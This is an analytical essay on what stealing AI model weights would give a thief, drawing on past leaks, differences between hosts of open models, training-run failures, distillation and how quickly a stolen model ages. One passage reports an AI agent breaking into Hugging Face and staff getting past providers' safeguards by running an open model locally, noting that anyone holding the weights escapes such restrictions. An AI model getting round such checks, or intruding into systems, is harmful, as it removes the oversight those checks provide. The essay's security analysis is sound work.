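The best evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen model would come from an actual theft, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have come to light in the year since. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of extracting capabilities from American models, but the accusation concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

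This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights. A government that had stolen them would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a RAND scale. The third level should keep out criminals but not a highly capable government. Anthropic objected that the assessors had no access to its internal systems. But *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Anthropic's August risk report described the most sophisticated state attackers as "out of scope" for its safeguards. Neither article mentions a theft.

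This section therefore has to use leaks and deliberate releases as proxies for theft, since in both cases people who did not train a model obtained its weights and tried to use them.

### Three leaks

In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The stolen weights of its new image generator were soon circulating online, along with much of its source code. Bengio and colleagues presumably leave out the theft because they cover general-purpose AI, and NovelAI's model only generated pictures.

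NovelAI had built its generator from Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights and code were public, so hobbyists could load the leaked file into programs they already had on their home computers. Within a day or so, the developer of the most popular program had added support for one of NovelAI's extensions. At first the pictures often looked worse than those from the paid service. Users worked out that the service added extra words to every prompt and used the output of an earlier layer of the text encoder than usual. They also shared a picture that the official service had generated from known settings, and others could confirm that their setup was right by reproducing it.

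Hobbyists modified the leaked model without any training by averaging its weights with those of another model:

new w = a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the values of the same weight in the two models, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. The method works when both models descend from the same original, as many of the hobbyists' models did. It takes minutes on a home computer, and the user can choose a by looking at the pictures the merged model makes. Many of the anime generators that spread over the following months are thought to contain some of NovelAI's weights.

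The second leak involved a language model. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had already published the architecture and the code for running the model, so outsiders lacked little except the weights. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the smallest version on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits. Another user soon had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, at about ten seconds per token. Some early users found the text disappointing until a developer, Shawn Presser, reported that better settings for picking tokens greatly improved it.

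Adapting the model was almost as quick. On 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. They had trained it on 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model generated for less than $500. The training took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Meta's original training of that model took 82,432 chip-hours, according to its paper, about 3,400 times the 24 that Stanford used. Meta had intended the weights for academics like the Stanford researchers, but people with leaked copies soon did the same kind of training. Such brief training mainly brings out abilities that a model already has.

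In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of one of the company's early customers. Mistral had developed it from Llama 2, the open-weight successor to LLaMA, so existing programs could run it at once. The leaker had posted only compressed versions, which are awkward to train further. The best of them had roughly 5 bits per weight. Outsiders soon converted one back to the usual 16-bit format. The conversion could not restore the lost precision, but it let them train the model and blend it with others.

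All three leaks were easy cases because the outsiders already knew the architecture. These cases are a poor guide to how long someone would need to get a model with a secret and unusual design running.

The speed also partly reflects how many people were trying. The dates above record the first success among perhaps thousands of attempts, whereas a government would probably rely on a few secret teams. Suppose that a team needs 30 days on average and has a constant chance of success for as long as it keeps trying. If 100 such teams work independently, the fastest will finish after an average of 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3 days, or about seven hours. The leak dates are closer to this fastest time than to the 30-day average, which is the figure a government planning a theft would want to know.

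### Identical weights on different hosts

Openly released models provide better measurements because many companies run the same weights and anyone can test the results. These companies, called hosts, download the weights, run them on their own servers and charge for access.

In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI had released that month. It tested each host's copy 32 times on a mathematics competition for American school students. Willison recorded the median scores in mid-August and again five days later in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025).

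| Host | Score on 15 August | Score on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

CompactifAI's score, the lowest, is misleading because the company deliberately compresses the models it sells, so its weights were not the same. Among the others, the gap between best and worst was four questions out of 30. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that always used the medium reasoning setting, even when customers requested more. Microsoft's engineers fixed this within days of the first results. Nobody had yet explained Amazon's score, which fell by one question between the two dates.

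Tool calls, in which a model has other software run a search or open a file, are harder for the software around the model to handle than mathematics questions, because each request must have exactly the right format. Moonshot found that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts and published a test so that customers could check (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents one version of the test, it sends each host a fixed set of prompts and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* summarizes one round of results, in which similarity to the official service ranged from 48.93% to 99.26%.

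vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's service, given 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, made 1,286 valid tool calls with no format errors. An engineer ran the same test on his own copy of the model, using vLLM, and got only 218 valid calls. He then traced the causes of the shortfall one by one.

The main cause was a missing marker, a few special characters that should end a chat model's prompt to signal the start of its reply. For security, vLLM passed on only the options that a model's files explicitly declared, and Kimi's files had not declared the option that added the marker. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and never called a tool. A second fault arose when an earlier message was empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure, which Kimi's template printed into the prompt as if it were part of the conversation.

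The third fault concerned the labels that identify each tool call. If earlier messages contained labels in another system's format, Kimi sometimes copied that format, and vLLM then discarded an otherwise correct call. Moonshot's service avoided this problem by renaming all the old labels before passing them to the model. Outsiders could not have learned of this step from the weights. In Collins's scheme this is mismatched salience, because Moonshot's staff knew about the renaming but had no reason to think outsiders needed to be told.

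Moonshot's engineers helped with the diagnosis and corrected the model's published files. The number of valid calls then rose to about 1,000. A quarter of the calls still failed, often because the model tried to use tools that were not available for that request. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a program called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent, and Moonshot was helping to add a similar check. The engineer had closed most of the gap, but only with Moonshot's help and a target he could measure his results against.

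Moonshot later extended its tests to images, mathematics and coding. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd results to hosts that used the wrong settings for picking tokens. The company now enforces the correct settings on its own service. It also found that subtler differences were widespread. A mathematics test with long answers, for example, exposes faults in the cache and damage from compression that shorter tests miss. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on 16 chips. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. It concluded that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must also be open.

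Hardware may account for some of the differences. Durner, a blogger who ran security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, sometimes found gaps of 10 percentage points or more between a consumer graphics card and a data-centre chip. The two machines also ran different software, so the chips may not have caused the gaps.

Some hosts save money at the expense of quality. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a wider comparison, using its own copy of each model as the reference. Some hosts of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive hosts scored no more than half as high as the reference on a set of hard science questions. These hosts may know how to run the model properly, so the differences in scores between hosts overstate the effect of missing knowledge.

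However, gpt-oss-120b had been public for a year by then, and some hosts still scored 22% on a tool-call test where the reference scored 37%. Not every fault was fixed as quickly as Azure's was in 2025. Customers complain more readily about a poor mathematics score than about an occasional failed tool call, and a host may not think the remaining errors are worth an engineer's time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, had the most encouraging results for outsiders. Most of its hosts matched the reference within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis, which had not trained the model either, produced that reference by following DeepSeek's published instructions, and this was enough to score only slightly below DeepSeek's own service.

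### Anthropic's faults in its own service

Developers can also have trouble running their own models. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults.

The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August made it worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. In the second fault, a wrong setting on the Google chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very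 unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers.

The third fault was in how the software picked the next token on Google's chips. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, carried out some steps in 32 bits. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens as the most likely, and the best one was sometimes excluded. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had hidden for eight months, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

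The makers of Fogbank had relied on an impurity in a similar way. A thief who copied Anthropic's software in July 2025 would have gotten the workaround and its protection without understanding either. If the thief had instead taken only the weights and written new software to run them on Google's chips, they could have run into the fault without knowing that Anthropic had avoided it.

Even the people who had built the system struggled to find the faults. Anthropic's usual tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that Anthropic announced fixes for two faults on 9 September and discovered three days later that one of the faults had also affected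 an older model. The engineers eventually gave up the shortcut and accepted slightly slower software.

A thief would avoid many of these difficulties. Two of the faults occurred only on Google's chips, and the other came from routing traffic among many servers, which someone with a single server doesn't need to do. The faults also made Claude worse without stopping it from working. They would matter a great deal to a company with paying customers, but probably less to someone who can retry a task when an answer looks wrong.

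The programs that turn a model into an agent can fail independently of the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a later drop in quality in spring 2026 to three changes to the company's coding tool and related products. The model and the software that ran it were unaffected.

### Businesses built on other companies' weights

By 2026 many companies depended on models they had not trained. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. Downloads do not prove use, but some of the users are well known. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, a November 2026 article in The Record, describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and said that businesses chose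 the Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs had some reason to stress how common this use is, because they consider it a security risk, but the companies would be unlikely to use models they could not get to work.

Companies have been able to host even very large models. Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that its 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the largest known open-weight model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 11 services that offer it. *Born To Be Agentic* describes outside companies as quick to offer the previous generation, Kimi K2. Running models is these firms' business, so their speed is a better guide to what a well-equipped thief could do than to what a beginner could.

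Hugging Face used an open model for urgent work in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff first sent the records of the attack to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Z.ai had released that model on 16 June, a month before the disclosure, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. The speed is unsurprising because Hugging Face employs experts in running models. The episode also shows that anyone who holds the weights, including a thief, escapes the restrictions that a provider places on its customers.

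Some companies have gone further and retrained the models. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the American search company Perplexity published a version it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity said the retraining had not harmed the model's reasoning. Further training can therefore remove behaviour that the developer put in on purpose, and it takes far less work than building a model.

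Cursor put much more effort into adapting an open model. In March 2026 its developers acknowledged that they had built their coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One of them, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the base, which would mean that Cursor used about three times as much computing for further training as Moonshot had used for the original. Cursor had an interest in emphasizing its own contribution, but its experience suggests that a company may need a large budget and its own training staff to turn someone else's weights into a leading product, even though it can skip the initial training. Moonshot said that Cursor had used a training platform run by another American company, Fireworks, so part of the necessary know-how was for sale.

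Developers write much of their software for particular chips, usually Nvidia's, so a Chinese owner of an American model might have to adapt it to run on Huawei's chips. In February 2025, 12 days after DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese host SiliconFlow and Huawei's cloud business began offering the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The companies had a head start because R1 has the same architecture as a model DeepSeek had released the previous December. They said R1 ran about as well on Ascend as on high-end graphics chips, but they made this claim while advertising the service.

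DeepSeek has since made such moves easier. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of these models, V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek was running its own model, so this does not show how an outsider would do. But anyone can now read the code, including engineers who need to run a different model on the same chips. The code will help them most if that model has a similar design to DeepSeek's, and nobody outside the leading American companies knows how similar those companies' models are.

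### How a thief's position would differ

A host that downloads an open model can also get instructions and help with running it. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, for example, gives users of that model ready-made commands and explains how to separate its reasoning from its answers. If something goes wrong, the host can search for reports of the same fault or write to the developer, as the engineer with the failing tool calls did. Someone with stolen weights cannot ask for help without revealing the theft. Cursor could also rent a training platform openly, which would be risky for a thief.

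A thief may have the developer's internal code, which hosts of open weights lack. The NovelAI intruder took source code as well as weights. Code takes up far less space than a large model's weights, so an attacker who can copy a terabyte unnoticed could probably also copy any code within reach. That code would contain the prompt format, the right settings and safeguards like Moonshot's Enforcer, which an open release may leave out. But a large company's code is likely to depend on its own servers and other internal programs, and separating out the useful parts could take longer than writing new software for a simple task.

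If the developer sells access to the stolen model, the thief might also be able to check the copy against the original by sending both the same prompts, much as NovelAI's users compared their test picture. Moonshot's test finds faulty hosts the same way. The answers would not match word for word, because models pick tokens partly at random and the public service may add instructions or filters, but large differences in benchmark scores would still be easy to see.

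People also learn the skills a thief would need by working with open models. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, few people outside the large laboratories had run such a model. By the end of 2026, engineers in many countries did so for a living, using free software that already supported dozens of designs. A government could hire some of them. They would still have trouble with a design unlike anything public, but they would notice a missing marker or a wrong setting much sooner than the first hosts did.

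A developer could measure the remaining gap by giving an outside team the weights of an unreleased model, without code or documentation, and timing how long the team took to match the developer's own scores. The Nth Country Experiment tested newcomers in a similar way but had to stop at a paper design, whereas a test with weights could continue until the model worked.

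## The know-how needed to train the next model

The companies that retrained open models, such as Perplexity and Cursor, began with weights that a Chinese laboratory had already trained. A thief with a working copy of a stolen model is in a similar position. They can use the model and change its behaviour, but once its developer releases a better one, they have to steal again, wait for a free release or learn to train a model themselves.

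### Further training and starting again

Further training adjusts weights that already work, and it can take little data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a team that retrained all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, on 128 Huawei chips. The run had 800 steps, each with 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens, so it used at most 0.84 billion tokens. It finished without a failed step, which shows that the process was stable but doesn't show that the model became more useful.

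Training a model from scratch takes far more data and computing power. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, about 13,000 times as many as in the Huawei run. The training occupied 384 Nvidia chips for nearly a month.

The table compares the two jobs for a thief who already has the stolen model running.

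| Need | Further training of the stolen model | Training a stronger model from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Thousands to millions of examples of the wanted behaviour | Trillions of tokens of varied text, then the same kind of examples |
| Code | Public training programs, if they support the design | Programs that keep hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks |
| Experiments | Short runs on the stolen model itself | Many small runs to choose the design, data and settings |
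| Judgment | Which examples to use, and whether the model really improved | What to change, which warnings to ignore and when to start again |

Experiments matter because published advice doesn't always carry over to a new model. Researchers had recommended that code make up 25% of the training text. Hugging Face's staff tried this for SmolLM3, but scores on English tests fell significantly, so the staff settled on 10%. A thief could not read that figure from the finished weights, and even a thief who had it would need to test whether it suited a different model.

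Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher with a single server reproduced the main stages of further training within weeks, using an open recipe inspired mainly by SmolLM3. Competing with the best products is harder, and Cursor needed a large computing budget to do so. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. A thief with no customers would lack that feedback, even if they understood the method well.

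### Methods short enough to overhear

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is RAND's sequel to its 2024 report on protecting model weights. It is about protecting algorithmic insights, which it defines as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include ways to design and train a model, refine it afterwards and run it cheaply. The definition excludes the weights, the raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

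The study drew on 20 experts in AI research, hardware and security, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed separately. They judged which attackers could carry out which kinds of theft and which defences would work. The researchers also conducted interviews and searched the literature. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that spies and insiders were among the main dangers.

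A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but many employees need the training methods for their daily work. A training recipe may exist as code on several computers, in an internal document, in messages between colleagues and in the memory of the people who devised it.

Some of the most valuable insights are very short. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowledge like this is secret rather than tacit. A competent engineer who heard it could start using it, just as the laser builders could have used one sentence about the capacitor lead.

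But RAND's category also includes training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, and knowledge that exists only in experts' minds. The study does not estimate how much belongs to each kind. Its questions to the experts covered theft and defence, not how long a thief would need to put a method to use.

Anyone who can apply the methods can train a model with much less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall to 2^(−12/8), or about 35%, of the earlier amount in a year. On this estimate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing.

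Thieves would still need chips, data and engineers, as the RAND report acknowledges. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and trial runs. Analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other work, so the difference between the two figures is not the cost of the experiments. Even so, someone who budgeted only for the final run would have far too little money.

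The RAND report mentions in a note that a thief may be able to work out some of the methods from the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks the weights reveal the architecture but not much else. A model trained on its developer's internal documents would be an exception, since the thief might get it to repeat trade secrets. Banerjee adds that an intruder able to take the weights has probably also taken many of the methods. The finished weights alone would not show which designs the developer tried and abandoned, or what its staff did when training went wrong.

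### Training runs that went wrong

Meta published an unusually full record of such problems. In November 2021 it began training OPT-175B, an attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3, whose weights were not public. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and that staff took more than 100 machines out of service. Meta also released the engineers' daily logbook so that other researchers could build on the work. Lockwood puts its length at 114 pages and estimates that training was in progress for only 52% to 59% of the period. The true share may be higher, because the estimate assumes the chips always worked at their quoted top speed.

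Even when the machines worked, the loss, a measure of the model's errors, sometimes began to climb instead of falling. The engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier saved copy, or checkpoint, and making smaller adjustments to the weights. They chose the checkpoint by looking for warning signs. Before the loss climbed, the last layer's outputs tended to grow, and a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero tended to collapse. The engineers also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and they changed back.

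OPT-175B is also a test of how well a model can be reproduced from documents. Meta's staff largely followed the settings in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. They didn't have GPT-3's weights and reported no help from OpenAI. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on three. It lagged behind GPT-3 when the prompt included examples. The paper, together with Meta's own skill and two months of improvisation, was enough to reproduce much of GPT-3's ability. Nobody knows how much less improvisation Meta would have needed with OpenAI's help.

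Hugging Face's staff had to find a fault in SmolLM3 that didn't show up in its loss, which was falling normally. After about a trillion tokens, the model was scoring worse on tests than its predecessor had at the same stage, although the predecessor was little more than half the size. The staff had already tested nearly every change they had made to the design and data. One of the few untested differences was that the software had split each layer between two chips, because SmolLM3 was too big for one.

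The staff trained a smaller model with and without splitting each layer across two chips, and the split version did worse. They then compared the weights and found that both chips had started from the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting weights, so the two halves of each layer were not independent as they should have been. They fixed this with a few lines of code within a day of noticing the poor scores, then threw away the trillion tokens of training and started again.

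They noticed the problem only because they had saved checkpoints from the earlier model. Someone who stole only the finished weights would know how good the model was at the end of training, but not how good it should be a tenth of the way through.

Experience helped with another fault in the same project. After the staff replaced a slow program that fed data to the chips, the loss became noisier. This reminded them of a bug from a few years earlier, when their software had shuffled documents but not the passages within each batch. They checked the new program and found that it was reading long files straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. A newcomer would probably have taken longer to think of looking there.

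*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training problem whose cause NVIDIA's engineers never found. Signals in the model's early layers began to spike after about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked drastically at around 11 trillion. A secondary measure, which tracks how well the model predicts tokens further ahead, went wrong before the main loss did. The engineers compared the run with a smaller model's and found some suspicious patterns, including parts of the network that received hardly any work, but no "smoking gun". They decided to cut the training short at 20 trillion tokens. A thief with all of NVIDIA's files would have faced the same unexplained problem.

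DeepSeek's staff found by trial how to stop loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the spikes from coming back, but two changes did. One was to decide in advance which of the model's blocks, or experts, would handle each token, so that the choice no longer changed in step with the rest of the network. The other was to cap some of the numbers inside the network, for instance by keeping one set between −10 and 10. Both changes were probably hard to discover, but another developer can copy them now that DeepSeek has published them.

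### How training skill gets written down

Engineers can now explain some loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites earlier researchers who fed the same data to a model from different checkpoints and found that the spikes did not recur, so bad data alone could not be the cause. The paper distinguishes a spike's immediate trigger from the instability that makes a model vulnerable to it, and identifies a cause for one type of spike that appears only after prolonged training. People likewise knew what worked for the laser's capacitor lead before anyone could explain why.

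Other spikes have simple causes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early ones to stretches of repetitive data, such as a single repeated token. It also describes 16 faint dips in the loss in each phase of training. The team had divided the data into 16 parts, with duplicate texts at about the same place in each. After checking that the dips did no harm, the team left them alone. Knowing what to ignore saves time, as it did for the laboratory that made its electrodes from banister rail.

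Software now does some of the monitoring during training, and a thief can download reports about it for free. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that catches three common faults early, including experts (subnetworks of the model) that stop working while the usual statistics still look healthy. It reports only one loss spike in the entire run. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) project applied the same spike detector to all its training runs and calculated whether the size of recent weight updates gives warning of a spike.

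According to Hugging Face, two or three people with enough chips could probably now carry out the main training of a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. This estimate doesn't account for experience, and the company says each run brings new surprises, even for a team that has trained a dozen models. It believes teams learn mainly by training often. If so, a thief's first model will probably be worse than a practised team's, but the thief should improve with each attempt.

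These records come from teams that finished a model and chose to publish, so they reveal little about projects that failed. They also cannot show what the leading American companies know and keep secret.

### What researchers' pay suggests

AI companies would have less reason to pay very large sums for people if they could get everything they needed from papers and code. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in senior roles could expect such sums. That summer, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

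But the pay can be high even if the skill is easy to teach. The $250 million comes to $62.5 million a year. A company that spent $10 billion a year on computing would recover this if the researcher made its training 0.63% more efficient. The new employer may also be paying partly for secrets, which a recruit could pass on in an afternoon. Hiring someone also keeps them from a rival, and a famous name attracts other recruits. A bidding war between a few very rich companies can push pay well above what the work is worth.

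The later performance of Meta's models is more informative. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In April 2025, before the hiring, Meta's best new model scored 133.0 on this index, 11.6 points below the leading model. Meta's Muse Spark, released a year later, was 6.0 points behind the leader at that time. The new staff may well have helped, but Meta also spent heavily on chips, and all developers had another year of published research to draw on.

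Chips alone do not seem to be enough. NVIDIA makes the chips that most of its rivals use, yet Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143.1 in June 2026, almost eight points below a model Moonshot released in April. A lack of know-how could explain the gap, but NVIDIA also had to shorten the training run and may have cared more about making the model cheap to use.

### How a stolen model ages

Epoch AI's index also gives a rough idea of how long a stolen model stays valuable. Suppose that a thief copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release, 9 June 2026. It scored 162.5, the highest score up to then. Since September 2024 the best score had risen by about 14 points a year. If that continued, the stolen model would fall behind the best one by

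gap = 14 × t

where t is the number of years since the theft. The gap would be 7 points after six months and 14 after a year.

The thief's lead over people who had stolen nothing would also have shrunk. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, 5.15 points below Claude Fable 5. If open-weight models also gain 14 points a year, one of them would match the stolen model a little over four months later (5.15 ÷ 14 = 0.37 years). The theft would then have given the thief a lead of less than six months over anyone with an internet connection and enough chips.

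The date is approximate because Epoch AI's margins of error for the two models overlap slightly and a single index hides differences between tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot itself published results. A thief who took a model before its release would have a longer lead. At the average rate, a three-month head start would be worth 3.5 points.

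Actual lags are about the same length. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Gaining 8 points would normally take nearly seven months, but the leading models had improved unusually quickly that winter and spring. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag is longer for some skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking and related tasks in October 2026.

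A stolen model's weights do not change, so it becomes outdated only relative to newer models. Someone who wants it for one particular job can use it for years. But a government that wants to keep up with the leading developers would have to keep stealing, as East Germany did, or be able to train its own models.

### Distillation

Distillation offers a way to gain some of a model's ability without learning how its makers trained it. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. A customer who pays for access normally sees only the words the teacher chose. Someone with the teacher's weights can also see how likely it thought every other token was, and can train the student to match all of these probabilities by reducing the loss

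L = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, pᵢ is the student's, and Σ sums over every token in the vocabulary. The student can then learn, for example, that two words were almost equally suitable. A thief with the weights can also run as many queries as their chips allow, with no provider to notice and close the account.

Distillation can work better than training the student model directly. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning and almost 73% after training on R1's answers. But DeepSeek had to build R1 before using it as a teacher.

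Developers and officials disagree about how much Chinese companies relied on the output of American models to train their own, and the developers on both sides have a commercial interest in being believed. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. American security agencies made similar accusations in September. DeepSeek had earlier said that its R1 model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data might contain some AI-written text.

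Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the methods that helped DeepSeek compete with much less computing power. This does not settle the dispute, because DeepSeek's papers report that it distilled from its own reasoning models.

If each answer had 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, the 16 million exchanges would provide 32 billion tokens for distillation. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it is nearly 40 times what the team with the Huawei chips used for further training, so the exchanges could have helped a good deal in the later stages. However, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence about that company.

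One would expect a steady lag of several months whether Chinese developers trained on the answers of each new American model or read the same papers but had fewer chips. A period when American companies managed to block distillation would provide better evidence, since the lag should then grow if Chinese developers had been relying on it. Even a developer that relied heavily on American answers would have needed to keep its own training runs stable, and DeepSeek's staff had to find their own fix for the loss spikes in V4.

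## Whether a stolen model can replace missing experts

DeepSeek's engineers fixed the loss spikes by trial and error. A thief without such engineers could ask the stolen model what to try, or have it write the code and run the experiments, which was never possible with a stolen centrifuge drawing. The argument that stolen documents are not enough depends on the thief having nobody to learn from, and a good enough model would weaken that assumption.

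### Research on the next model

Banerjee sees a model's ability to speed up AI research as a good reason to steal it before its release. In his hypothetical example, a developer uses a future model internally, making its AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it far easier to overtake the leader. He thinks a model without this effect may be less worth stealing. Banerjee describes his post as hastily written.

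Current models seem to fall well short of replacing missing experts. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster but does not yet believe it has doubled the speed.

In September 2026 Anthropic also estimated how much of this research its own models lead. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way to keep the public informed, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), summarizes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the tasks on Epoch AI's automation scale.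 On that scale, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. Because Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, any bias they share would affect these figures.

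If the 26% of the work that Claude leads had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work that it does not lead, so the true gain may be larger than this share implies. To reach Banerjee's factor of five, AI would have to remove 80% of the time that research takes.

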